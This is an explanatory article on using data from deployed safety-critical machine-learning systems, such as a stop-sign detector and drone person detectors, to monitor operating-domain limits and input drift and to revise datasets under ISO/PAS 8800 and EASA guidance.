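# Using data from deployed systems to monitor inputs and revise datasets in safety-critical machine learning

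## The datasets of a safety-critical system before and after release

A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Engineers put such components into cars, aircraft and medical devices, which are safety-critical systems because their failure can injure people, damage the environment or cause a large financial loss. Before release, developers train the component on one dataset and test it on another. Both datasets represent the inputs they expect the component to receive. After release, the manufacturer can record some of the real inputs, compare them with the expected ones, and correct the datasets where the expectations were wrong.

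Field data consists of recorded inputs, and any outputs or outcomes, from a system in use. Offline testing measures a model before release on a fixed dataset, for which people have chosen the mix of items and labelled each one with the correct answer. In field data, the mix depends on what the system encounters, and the correct answers are usually missing. Much of the disagreement about how to use field data stems from these two differences.

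### A stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report from the British standards body BSI, uses the example of a camera-based road-sign detector for a self-driving vehicle in the UK. A pre-processing step evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and can reject an image that is too dark or too noisy. The detector then draws a box around each object it finds, and a classifier labels each box, for example as "stop sign". Other parts of the vehicle combine these results over many frames, add information from other sensors and decide whether to brake.

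To set the safety requirement for stop signs, analysts decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept and estimate how many signs the vehicle will pass in that distance. These two numbers give a tolerable probability of missing any single sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign as the vehicle approaches, so the system's architect can work out how many of those frames need a correct detection. The vehicle's top speed and its braking on a bad surface determine how far away detection has to begin. Hawkins concludes that the component must detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections, because braking for a sign that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. A third allows an error of at most 1.2 metres in a sign's position. For the developers,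 Hawkins converts these requirements into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit.

The input space of this detector is everything the component may receive. Hawkins describes it both semantically, by real-world conditions such as weather, light and the state of the sign, and syntactically, by data format, such as image size and resolution. Hawkins defines the semantic side using the operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions under which the vehicle is meant to work safely. It is still useful to distinguish the input space from the ODD, because a camera keeps delivering images after the vehicle leaves its ODD.

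Hawkins gives four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data should include every viable combination, and the conditions should appear for every class of sign. The example used about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes, so there are 74,304 possible combinations of class and conditions. Even if half of those never occur on a road, there are fewer than two images on average for each of the rest. Real images are also unevenly distributed across the conditions. Heavy rain was too rare in the collection, so the developers in the example added synthetic images.

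An ODD lists what may occur, and the design distribution is how often the designers assumed each kind of input would occur when they built the datasets. In the stop-sign example, this assumption appears in the expected number of signs per 1,000 miles and, less visibly, in the 95% figure, which is an average over frames. Suppose a detector is right in 97% of clear frames and 80% of frames in dense fog (the numbers are invented). If fog makes up 5% of frames, the average is about 96% and the detector passes. If fog makes up 20%, the average is 93.6% and the same detector fails, even though the vehicle never left its ODD. Hawkins guards against this with a robustness requirement that the score of 0.90 hold across all the listed conditions, not just on average. But in a test with artificially hazed images, the model selected in the example kept that score only up to a haze level of 0.5, so its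 performance still depends on how much thick fog there is on the actual roads.

To compare field data with the design distribution, engineers need a reference sample, a stored set of inputs that represents that distribution. The training images are a poor choice. Hawkins's data requirements call for equal numbers of every sign, so the developers thinned out the speed-limit signs and merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class. Ordinary traffic would therefore differ from the training set from the first day. The final test images are also a poor choice because the testers deliberately added extreme conditions, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.

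### Five datasets

*What is ISO/PAS 8800 Standard?*, a summary by the vendor LHP, lists training, validation, test, production and field monitoring data as the five datasets in ISO/PAS 8800, the specification that Hawkins applies. Most of these have firmer definitions elsewhere. The specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), takes its AI terms from a general vocabulary standard unless they conflict with safety terms. That standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines test data as "data used to assess the performance of a final model" and adds that it shares no items with the training or validation data. It defines production data as data that a system acquires in operation and calculates an output for. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour,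 Patil and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes training and validation data. "Field monitoring dataset" is LHP's term for data that a manufacturer collects after release to monitor performance. The specification's contents list includes a section on field data collection, so the specification covers this activity, whatever it calls the data.

| Dataset | Role | In the stop-sign example |
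|---|---|---|
| Training | Fits the model | German road images with synthetic additions |
| Validation | Tunes settings and compares candidate models | A fifth of the images in each class, held back |
| Test | Measures the final model | A separate set, built by people outside the development team |
| Production | Everything the released model processes | Every camera frame from every vehicle in use |
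| Field monitoring | The part of the field data that the manufacturer keeps and organises in order to check the system | For instance, frames from approaches where the vehicle braked late |

Sources use the names of these datasets differently. Hawkins calls the held-back fifth "internal test data", but the developers use it to choose among candidate models, which makes it a validation set in the table's sense. Abbaspour and colleagues call the validation set the "development dataset", whereas Hawkins's "development data" is the training set. Safety engineers use "validation" to mean confirming that the AI system meets its safety requirements once it is installed in the vehicle. Some of these differences are only vocabulary, but confusing validation data with test data leads developers to overestimate the chosen model's performance, because a model selected from many candidates scores well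 partly by happening to suit the images used to select it.

Field data can also weaken the separation between training and test sets. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of consecutive video frames split between the two sets. The frames are nearly identical, so the test measures memorization. A vehicle produces such frames when it records its approach to a stop sign.

A field monitoring dataset contains only some of the production data, because no manufacturer needs every frame. A rule called a trigger determines which inputs a vehicle records. If the trigger responds to uncertain detections, difficult frames will be overrepresented in the dataset. It may then be excellent for finding faults, but it can't be used to estimate how common fog is. The frames also arrive without ground truth, the correct answer that a labelled item carries. Someone has to add it later, and ISO/IEC warn that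 even then the label may not match the real world.

### How the world can depart from the design

A distribution shift, or drift, is a difference between the inputs or outcomes that a system meets in use and those that its designers assumed. Let *x* be a camera frame and *y* the correct answer for it, here simply whether the frame contains a stop sign. P(x) describes how often each kind of frame occurs, P(y) how often the answer is yes, and P(y|x) which answer is correct for a given frame. The joint frequency of frames and answers factors in two ways:

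P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a University of York review, classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, winter brings more fog and darkness, but the correct label for a stop sign stays the same. The vehicle can also cause the shift, for instance when a camera starts to blur or a mounting starts to vibrate.

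In a label shift P(y) changes while P(x|y), the appearance of frames with and without a stop sign, does not. Imagine that the vehicle goes on sale in a region with three times as many stop signs per mile, all of the familiar design. A detector that misses one sign in a hundred still misses one in a hundred, but the number of misses per 1,000 miles triples, and that number was where the safety analysis began. (Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that is entirely new, though their formula describes the ordinary case given here.)

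In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes but, in Hodge and colleagues' definition, P(x) does not. Suppose a government gives hand-held stop boards at roadworks the same legal force as fixed stop signs. The roads look the same, but the correct answer for frames that show such a board changes from no to yes, so the old labels on stored frames of this kind are now wrong.

Comparing only inputs can reveal the fog and will probably reveal the extra stop signs, because they also alter the frames. It cannot reveal the new rule about roadworks. P(x) can also change without making the detector worse, as when a new model of car becomes popular. A harmful shift is one that raises the error or risk above a stated limit, as the extra fog did when it lowered the detection rate below 95%.

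Real changes tend to combine these types. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK, where vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. Hawkins's detector has a milder version of this problem from the start, because its images are German but it is meant for British roads. The developers removed signs that the UK does not use, and argued that the two cameras perform comparably and give the same resolution. Neither step accounts for Germans driving on the right, which puts most signs on the opposite side of the image from where they would appear in Britain. This may make no difference to a good detector, but images from British vehicles in use would be better evidence on that than argument.

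### What the model has learned, and the gaps in it

Hodge and colleagues draw a set of nested regions. The largest, W, is everything the system could encounter. W contains C, the ODD. M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned, lies inside C but does not fill it. M contains patches, marked B, where the model makes errors despite its training.

The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside C. A rare European sign falls inside C but outside M because the developers collected only a few training images of it. A sign belongs in B if the data was adequate but the model failed to learn it, for example because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score, which made the model worse at detecting that sign.

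The diagram is useful for field data because a missed sign calls for a different response in each region. Outside C, the manufacturer can keep the vehicle away from such places or widen the ODD and do the work that this entails. Between C and M, the natural response is to add more images. In B, more images of the same kind may change nothing, and the developers have to examine the model or its training. ODD monitors, which check whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD, cannot detect the problem in the last two cases. Hodge and colleagues count B as out-of-distribution relative to the model, but some images in B may look much like the training images, and a method that measures only resemblance would not flag them.

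Nobody can draw the diagram's border of M for an actual detector. The diagram also omits how often inputs occur, so it represents single inputs but not their mix. An out-of-distribution input is one frame unlike those in training. If the share of foggy frames rises from 5% to 20%, and every one of them resembles a training image, the distribution has shifted even though no frame is out-of-distribution. ISO's August 2024 draft of the specification likewise lists out-of-distribution data and distributional shift under separate headings in an annex.

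### ISO/PAS 8800 and the life cycle of a dataset

ISO published the specification in December 2024 for safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and its catalogue already marks the document for revision. The specification builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. ISO considers AI too varied and fast-moving for detailed product or process requirements, so it concentrates on the principles behind an assurance argument, the documented claims and evidence that a particular system is acceptably safe. The clauses cover safety management, assurance arguments, safety requirements, design, data, testing, safety analysis, measures during operation and software tools.

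Data has its own clause, and within it a dataset life cycle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives its purpose as finding the insufficiencies in a dataset that could affect safety, and proposing countermeasures. Abbaspour and colleagues describe six stages, which the stop-sign detector can illustrate:

1. Requirements state what the data must contain, such as only signs found on UK roads and boxes that enclose the whole sign even when a branch hides part of it.
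2. Design settles how to obtain the data, which parts to photograph and which to synthesise, and what to note about each image.
3. Implementation is the collecting and labelling. Hawkins has the labelling staff trained first, particularly on partly hidden signs.
4. Verification checks the result against the requirements. This is the kind of check that exposed the shortage of heavy rain (Hawkins calls it validation).
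5. Validation asks whether the dataset serves its intended use in realistic scenarios.
6. Maintenance monitors and updates the dataset for as long as the system is in operation.

Field data enters at maintenance, but it can prompt changes to earlier stages. Hawkins lists, among the specification's requirements, that the life cycle support iterative development and take account of "any insufficiencies observed during the AI system deployment phase". Suppose recorded misses cluster around signs half covered with snow. Snow is not among Hawkins's listed conditions, so adding a few hundred snowy pictures to the training set would still leave snow out of the requirements. The developers would have to go back to stage 1, add the condition, and work forward through design, collection and checking. A dataset revision is a controlled and versioned change of this kind, whether to a dataset or to the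 requirements it must meet. Sometimes it is better to limit the system's operation than to revise the data. For example, Hawkins mentions the possibility of allowing the vehicle to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

ISO's clause on operation covers the same material with a focus on the vehicle. Its headings start with field data collection, followed by the evaluation of field risk, countermeasures, and re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. Hawkins's example covers one pass through development and ends before the detector goes into service, so it does not address what the manufacturer should do with the first month of recordings.

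Engineers and researchers hold four views on how to use data from deployed systems. The first is that tests within a declared operating domain should establish safety, and that field data serves mainly to confirm that the system stays inside that domain. The second is that engineers should compare field inputs with the design distribution and treat a marked difference as a warning. The third is that they should track errors and harm directly, because inputs can change without consequence and errors can rise while the inputs look the same. The fourth is that developers should use deployed systems as a continuing source of new examples to improve the datasets and the next model.

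## The view that safety should be shown by tests within a declared operating domain

Aviation worked with declared limits long before machine learning. A flight envelope defines the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft type has to work properly. The manufacturer shows that the aircraft works properly throughout the envelope, and pilots stay inside it. Many aviation engineers would treat a machine-learning component the same way. Its developers would declare the conditions it is meant for, show that their data covers those conditions, and test a fixed model on that data. In service, a monitor would check that the conditions still hold, and a pilot or a simpler system would take over when they don't.

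One argument for this approach is that testing before deployment can reveal errors before they endanger the people on board. Engineers can test a fixed model on images whose correct answers they know, and another team can repeat the test and get the same result. A declared domain also limits what they have to test. A team can test a person detector at heights of 20 to 50 metres, in daylight, over an airfield, but not on everything a camera might see.

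The argument fits in one inequality. Suppose that the component hands over control whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Then:

P(error gets through) ≤ P(error | inside the domain) + P(outside the domain) × P(no alarm | outside the domain)

Tests of the model put an upper bound on the first term on the right, and tests of the monitor put one on the last factor. As an invented example, suppose the model is wrong in 1% of cases inside the domain, the aircraft is outside the domain 2% of the time, and the monitor misses 5% of the cases outside it. Then errors get through in at most 1.1% of cases. This holds even if the model is always wrong outside the domain, so testers don't need to know how it behaves there. But the bound assumes that the error rate inside the domain is the same in service as in the test, and most of the difficulties with this view come from that assumption.

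### EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out the approach in detail in a concept paper, the second issue of which (Issue 02) dates from March 2024. The paper covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. The agency says its objectives are not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but applicants can plan around them and the agency can refer to them in a certification project.

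In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a successor, Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. It accepted comments until 12 August, and still described the text as a proposal in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors (EASA, 2026). The agency has also begun to write rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), this is the first of two stages, and the second is to apply the framework to each aviation domain.

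EASA uses two terms where the car industry mostly uses one. The operational domain belongs to the whole system, such as an air taxi, and the operational design domain (ODD) belongs to the machine-learning component inside it. The ODD can be smaller, as when an aircraft flies day and night but its detector is only for daytime. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), quotes EASA's definition of the ODD, which includes the "range and distribution" of each operating parameter. The ODD therefore contains the design distribution, so an aircraft that flies at night 40% of the time, when its designers assumed 10%, has left its ODD even if night flying is allowed.

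The objectives in Issue 02 follow the component's life cycle. The applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces them to those of the whole system, then sets requirements for how complete and representative the data must be. Before release, the applicant verifies that the test data covers the whole ODD. The finished system must be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified range and distribution, and whether its outputs stay within their performance limits. It must warn users of unsafe conditions early enough for them to act. If too much risk remains, the applicant adds another layer of protection, such as a switch to a conventional backup.

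EASA wants more than tests within a declared operating domain. It also wants systems to record the operational data that investigators would need to explain the systems' behaviour afterwards. Its conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect degraded performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA's objectives don't specify how engineers should do all this. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its machine-learning component.

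### Offline testing and operational monitoring compared

Offline testing and operational monitoring do different jobs:

| | Offline testing | Operational monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often is this fixed model wrong on data that represents the declared domain? | Do the declared conditions hold now, and does the system still behave as it did in the tests? |
| Who chooses the sample | Testers, who can add rare conditions on purpose | Weather, traffic and operators; a trigger then selects what to keep |
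| Labels | A correct answer for every item | Usually none at the time; people may label some items later |
| Duration | Ends before release | Lasts as long as the system is in service |
| Error it risks | Passing a model that will fail in use, because use differs from the test data | Missing a dangerous change, or raising a false alarm |
| Action that follows | Release the model, rework it or narrow the domain | Warn the pilot, switch to a backup, or record data for a later dataset revision |

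The lack of labels does little to limit an ODD monitor. Checking that a drone is below 50 metres requires an altimeter, not a label for whether there is a person in the picture. The monitor can therefore work in flight, within a fraction of a second. But because it doesn't check whether a person is present, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the detector's last answer was right.

An error rate that seems small on a test set can be too high for a monitor that repeats its check for years. If a monitor checks 15 frames a second and raises a false alarm on one frame in 10,000 (an invented rate), it will interrupt the flight about every 11 minutes. An air taxi that can't use its detector may have to divert. Torens and colleagues also ask whether the component may resume after the aircraft returns to its ODD, or whether a single departure shuts it off for the rest of the flight. Shutting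 it off is cautious, but if the aircraft often strays over a limit, the component will rarely be available.

### What follows from a passed test

Suppose a detector makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error probability is *p*, a clean record like this has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

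If a detector makes no errors in 300 trials, the result supports an upper bound of about 1% on its error rate, at 95% confidence. A bound of 5% requires only 59 error-free trials, while a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. The confidence level means that a detector with an error rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors in that many trials. It is not the probability that the detector's error rate is below the bound.

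Independent trials are hard to get from cameras. At 15 frames a second, 20 seconds of video contain 300 frames, but if they all show the same person on the same patch of concrete, they are closer to one trial than to 300.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials, and that mix can change in use, as the share of fog did for the stop-sign detector. Suppose a detector misses 2% of objects by day and 12% at night, and the limit is 5%. If a share *q* of the objects appear at night, the overall miss rate is:

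0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.12 × q = 0.02 + 0.10q

With a night share of 10%, the rate is 3% and the model passes. If the operator later moves to a schedule with 40% of the work at night, the rate rises to 6%, and the same model exceeds the 5% limit, which it reaches at a night share of 30%. Night was always in the declared domain, so a monitor that checks only the permitted ranges raises no alarm. Even a test set of a million images, with 10% taken at night, would only have measured the 3% rate more precisely.

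Defenders of the view have a good answer, which is to apply the limit to each condition separately. If the detector misses at most 5% by day and at most 5% at night, it misses at most 5% under any mixture of the two, and nobody has to predict the schedule. The detector in the example would exceed the limit at night, and its developers would have to improve it or remove night from the domain. Hawkins's robustness requirement for the stop-sign detector follows the same logic.

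Bounding the miss rate at 5% in each of Hawkins's 1,728 combinations of conditions would take 59 trials without a miss per combination, or about 102,000 independent images in total, and more if the detector misses any. Each condition also mixes easier and harder cases. The 12% miss rate at night might be an average of 4% on lit roads and 20% on unlit ones, in equal parts. A move to the countryside, where fewer roads are lit, would then raise the miss rate without changing the share of night driving. Dividing the conditions more finely reduces this problem, but each new condition needs its own trials.

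### Showing that the data covers the domain

People can rely on a test only if they know that its data matches the operational design domain (ODD). *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides this match into completeness and representativeness, and focuses on the second. Data is complete if it includes the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if the conditions occur in the proportions that the ODD prescribes.

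The engineers first choose a target distribution for each parameter. They take it from real-world data if they have any, otherwise from representative simulations, then from a physical argument, and finally from expert judgment or standards. If none of these is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. They then divide the parameter's range into bins, usually 100, and compare the target share P(x) of each bin with the observed share Q(x), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

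D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the shares agree, and it grows when data is missing from bins that should contain it under the target. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give empty bins a share of one in a million. The score depends on this floor. With an even target over 100 bins and natural logarithms, one empty bin adds about 0.09 to the score, and with a floor of one in a billion it would add 0.16. They rate a score below 0.05 as excellent and a score of 0.5 or more as a failure. They chose these thresholds themselves, since EASA sets none.

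They tried this on simulated encounters between aircraft, with 1.97 million rows of data for each of two neural-network systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. One parameter in the system that tells pilots to climb or descend is the difference in altitude between the aircraft. The data for this parameter spanned 93% of the declared range and filled about 90% of the bins, but its divergence from the target was 1.04, a clear failure. Most of the recorded differences were under 500 feet, while the target extended towards 2,800 feet in both directions. A team that checked only for filled bins would have thought this data nearly complete.

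It is less clear whether the data or the target was wrong. The simulations all staged near collisions, so small altitude differences were to be expected, and the target was set by expert judgment because no representative real-world data were available. The paper presents the case as a demonstration of the method, which is fair, but a good score shows agreement with an assumption. Records from aircraft in service would be the best check on that assumption.

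EASA's guidance also names the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data could have come from a given distribution. The test did not work here because its statistic grows with the number of rows. With nearly 2 million rows, it rejected even the time to closest approach, whose values were almost perfectly uniform. Stefani and colleagues therefore also report Cramér's V, which they define as the square root of the statistic divided by the number of rows.

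Their printed values of V look too small. They report 0.0013 for the time to closest approach. By their formula, that implies a chi-squared statistic below 4, and with 100 bins the test would have easily accepted the data, but they report a strong rejection. They probably also divided by the square root of 99, the number of bins minus one. Without that extra division, the V for the altitude difference rises from 0.17, which they rate as good, to about 1.7, which is far beyond their threshold for failure and agrees with the KL divergence.

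Even a perfect test score can leave parts of the operating domain poorly tested. The paper requires every bin to contain at least one sample, but by the formula behind the 3/n rule, one correct answer gives an upper bound of 95% on the error rate in that bin, which is almost no information. The paper also compares distributions one parameter at a time and leaves combinations to the separate completeness check. Suppose that on a certain coast 20% of operation is at night and 20% is in fog, and most of the fog forms at night. A test set with the right share of each, but only a handful of foggy night images, could pass both checks and provide little evidence about the coast's most common kind of difficult flight.

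### From a specification to a runtime monitor

A written ODD is of no use in flight until software can compare it with sensor readings. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, automate most of this translation. Their target is RTLola, a formal language for checking streams of data against rules while a system runs. The work has four steps:

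1. An engineer builds a model of the domain in a graphical tool, as a tree with branches for the environment, fixed objects such as buildings and landing pads, and moving ones such as the drone itself. The full ranges in the tree describe the operational domain. The engineer selects narrower ranges within it as the ODD.
2. The tool exports the ODD as a structured text file. For the drone's altitude, the file gives limits of 20 and 50 metres, with warning levels at 25 and 45.
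3. A program turns every limit into an RTLola rule that raises an alarm when a reading crosses it. (RTLola's keyword for such a rule is "trigger", but the rule detects a violation and doesn't decide what to record.)
4. The engineer matches each name in the model with the corresponding column in the aircraft's log. This is still manual work.

Matching the names can be difficult because the ODD and the log may describe the same quantity differently. The ODD gives the altitude in metres above the ground, while the autopilot logs it in millimetres above sea level. In the paper's example, the finished rules raise alarms below 200 and above 230 metres, which are the original limits of 20 and 50 metres plus a ground height of 180 metres. If the drone then flew over a valley 30 metres lower, the monitor would accept a height of 80 metres above the ground, although the limit is 50. The monitor that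 DLR used in its flight tests avoids this error by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map.

Torens and colleagues checked the rules on logs from real drone flights and from a flight simulator, in which a script deliberately pushed a Boeing 737 outside its limits. In the drone logs, for instance, the monitor found a violation of the altitude limits. They ran these checks after the flights but intend the same rules to run on board.

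The method works only for conditions that a sensor can measure. An ODD may mention cobblestones, but few sensors can tell them from concrete. Some broad terms can be defined by measurable quantities, such as droplet size and the amount of rain for light rain. If the right sensor is missing or has failed, nobody can tell whether the aircraft is inside its ODD, and the paper concludes that it then can't safely use the component. Hawkins's stop-sign detector is a harder case because two of its declared conditions are how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. A monitor can't assess either until the sign has been found, which is the detector's own task.

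### DLR's flight tests

The best evidence that ODD monitoring is worthwhile comes from flights that DLR made in the first week of October 2022 at its test centre near Cochstedt, Germany. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi coming in to land. An onboard neural network searched the camera images for people, whom an air taxi must avoid when landing. The researchers used mannequins instead of real people. The declared ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a fenced-off area of the airfield. The researchers based these limits on their training data and engineering judgment.

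The drone flew the same route twelve times under different conditions. Six flights left the ODD on purpose, by flying at 10, 15 or 80 metres, at 15 metres per second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. One flight had no mannequins, and for the last one the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. From the 6,993 images, Torens and colleagues drew 587 at random and labelled them by hand. They then compared the detector's results on all of these with its results on the images inside the ODD:

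| | Precision (share of detections that were right) | Recall (share of people detected) |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

With a few simple readings such as height and speed, the team could separate images on which the detector worked fairly well from images on which it often failed. A monitor must do this for the inequality at the start of the section to hold. However, the size of the improvement depends on the design of the experiment. Half of the flights went outside the ODD, most of them far outside, and a drone in ordinary service would presumably stray less often and less far. The flights also provide little evidence on whether 50 metres is the right limit, because none were just above it.

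Inside the ODD, the detector still missed 13% of the people. A landing system can look at many frames, but the misses aren't independent, because a mannequin that blends into the concrete in one frame will probably blend into it in the next. The chance of missing someone ten times in a row is therefore higher than the roughly one in a billion that independence would imply. The test also covered only one airfield in good daylight, and the detector's training data included images from similar earlier flights. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that leaving the ODD is dangerous than that staying inside it is safe.

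The monitor marked the video that an operator watched on the ground and had no connection to the autopilot. In the design Torens and colleagues propose, a light warns the pilot when images fall outside the ODD, and a counter shows how many did so in the last 30 seconds. The pilot also always sees the images and can look for people without the detector's help.

### Inputs that meet every declared condition

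The most serious objection is that a declared domain may omit a property that matters, as the flight with the taped lens shows. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so it satisfied every limit on height, speed and angle, but its images were badly blurred. The researchers had foreseen that image quality might matter and computed four properties of each picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of contrast) were much the same with and without the tape. Only the amount of edges revealed the blur. Its highest value with the tape was 0.01, and its lowest without the tape was 0.1. If the experts the team consulted had not suggested edges, the monitor would have accepted the flight.

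Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use "novelty" for an input that lies inside the ODD by every declared parameter but would lie outside if the developers had declared one more. Their example is a takeoff model whose ODD consists of altitude and Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. A model trained on data from cooler air can therefore receive an altitude and Mach number that are within the ODD but were measured in warm air, and respond as if the air were cool. No ODD monitor checks temperature, because the ODD does not include it.

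Bad data can also look valid. If a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, an aircraft far above the takeoff domain appears to be inside it. Independent sensors can help, because one can check another. Kaakai and colleagues are less hopeful about detecting novel inputs, because if engineers could detect them in operation, they would already have added the missing parameter to the ODD. An output check can still catch the error if the model's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise the main defence is to identify the parameters thoroughly during development.

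This weakens the inequality because novelty inputs count as inside the domain, so the errors they cause belong to the term that the offline test is supposed to bound. The test does bound that term if novelty inputs are as common in the test data as in service, but developers who didn't know about a condition had no reason to collect examples of it.

Kaakai and colleagues reply that the declared domain can be revised. Engineers can analyse data from aircraft in service, add a parameter such as temperature or change a range, and then collect data and test again. In their example of a range that was too narrow, the developers had declared takeoff speeds up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this, so the domain in actual operation extends to 0.5. This seems a good reply, but it means that field data help define the domain after release, as well as confirming that the system stays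 within it.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go further and derive the whole ODD from recorded data. Each recorded state of the aircraft becomes the centre of a smooth bump, which has height 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x, the method combines the heights αᵢ(x) of all the bumps:

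α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

The state counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using held-out recorded states, so that it excludes about 10% of states like them. It can also take states known to be outside the ODD and shrink the nearby bumps until α there falls well below the threshold. Because α falls gradually, a monitor could warn a pilot before the aircraft reaches the boundary.

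The method was tested on the same two kinds of collision-avoidance system that Stefani and colleagues used, and the intended ODD of each system was known. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the chosen threshold it recognised only 59% of the states inside the ODD for one system and 46% for the other, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. When a region was cut out of the data, the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, still accepted 55% of points from that region, while the method accepted 4%. After points from the region were added as known examples from outside the ODD, the method accepted about 0.6%.

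Christensen and colleagues warn that the result describes where data is dense, not where operation is safe. The method will include a dangerous condition in the ODD if aircraft often fly through it, and exclude a harmless one that nobody has recorded. They also haven't evaluated what happens when conditions change between development and operation, which is the situation a monitor is meant to handle. The method can't discover missing parameters either. It draws a better boundary using altitude and Mach number, but it will leave temperature out of the ODD if the recordings don't include it.

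To find the missing parameter, engineers need data from cases in which the component failed even though every declared condition held. A vehicle that records data only when its ODD monitor raises an alarm will not capture those cases.

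## The view that field inputs should be compared with the design distribution

An ODD monitor checks only the conditions that its designers listed. Many machine-learning engineers would compare the inputs themselves with the design distribution. They store a reference sample and measure how much recent field inputs differ from it. If the difference passes a threshold, they treat it as a warning that the test results may no longer apply.

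The main advantage of comparing field inputs with the design distribution is that it requires no labels. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, note that labels usually arrive late or not at all, so a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. Their examples include a camera lens that degrades and a hospital that replaces a scanner. The hospital's images change on the first day, but confirming a missed tumour may take months. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, also give late or missing labels as the reason drift is commonly used as a stand-in for performance.

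Comparing inputs can also warn engineers before anyone gets hurt. They can notice that fog is becoming more common while the detector still works in it, whereas they can count missed stop signs only after vehicles have missed them. The comparison may also reveal a change in a property that nobody thought to declare. When DLR taped over its drone's lens, a general-purpose description of the images would probably have differed from that of the reference sample, without an expert having to suggest edges as a property to measure.

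There is also a mathematical argument. Let e(x) be the probability that a fixed model is wrong on input x. Its overall error rate is:

error rate = Σ P(x) · e(x)

If the mix of inputs P(x) and the correct answers both stay the same, the error rate from before release still holds in the field, even if nobody knows e(x) for any particular input. But a change in the mix doesn't always do harm. Comparing inputs also can't confirm that the correct answers have stayed the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes that assumption as typically unverifiable without explicit testing.

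### Choosing a reference sample, features and a window

To make this comparison, the manufacturer of the stop-sign detector would have to draw a separate reference sample, because the training and final test images don't represent ordinary traffic. It could take frames from development drives, with road types, weather and light in the proportions that the designers assumed. The developers must keep these frames out of training, because a network tends to give higher confidence scores to images it was trained on than to new ones. A comparison with training images could therefore raise an alarm on the first day.

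In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of shift detectors, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) fitted their feature extractors on training images and ran the tests on held-out ones. They also found that a supposedly random split can fail such a test. Their tests detected a shift between the training and test images supplied with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test images were more open and centred. A reference sample can therefore differ from data supposedly drawn from the same distribution in ways that nobody intended and that don't matter.

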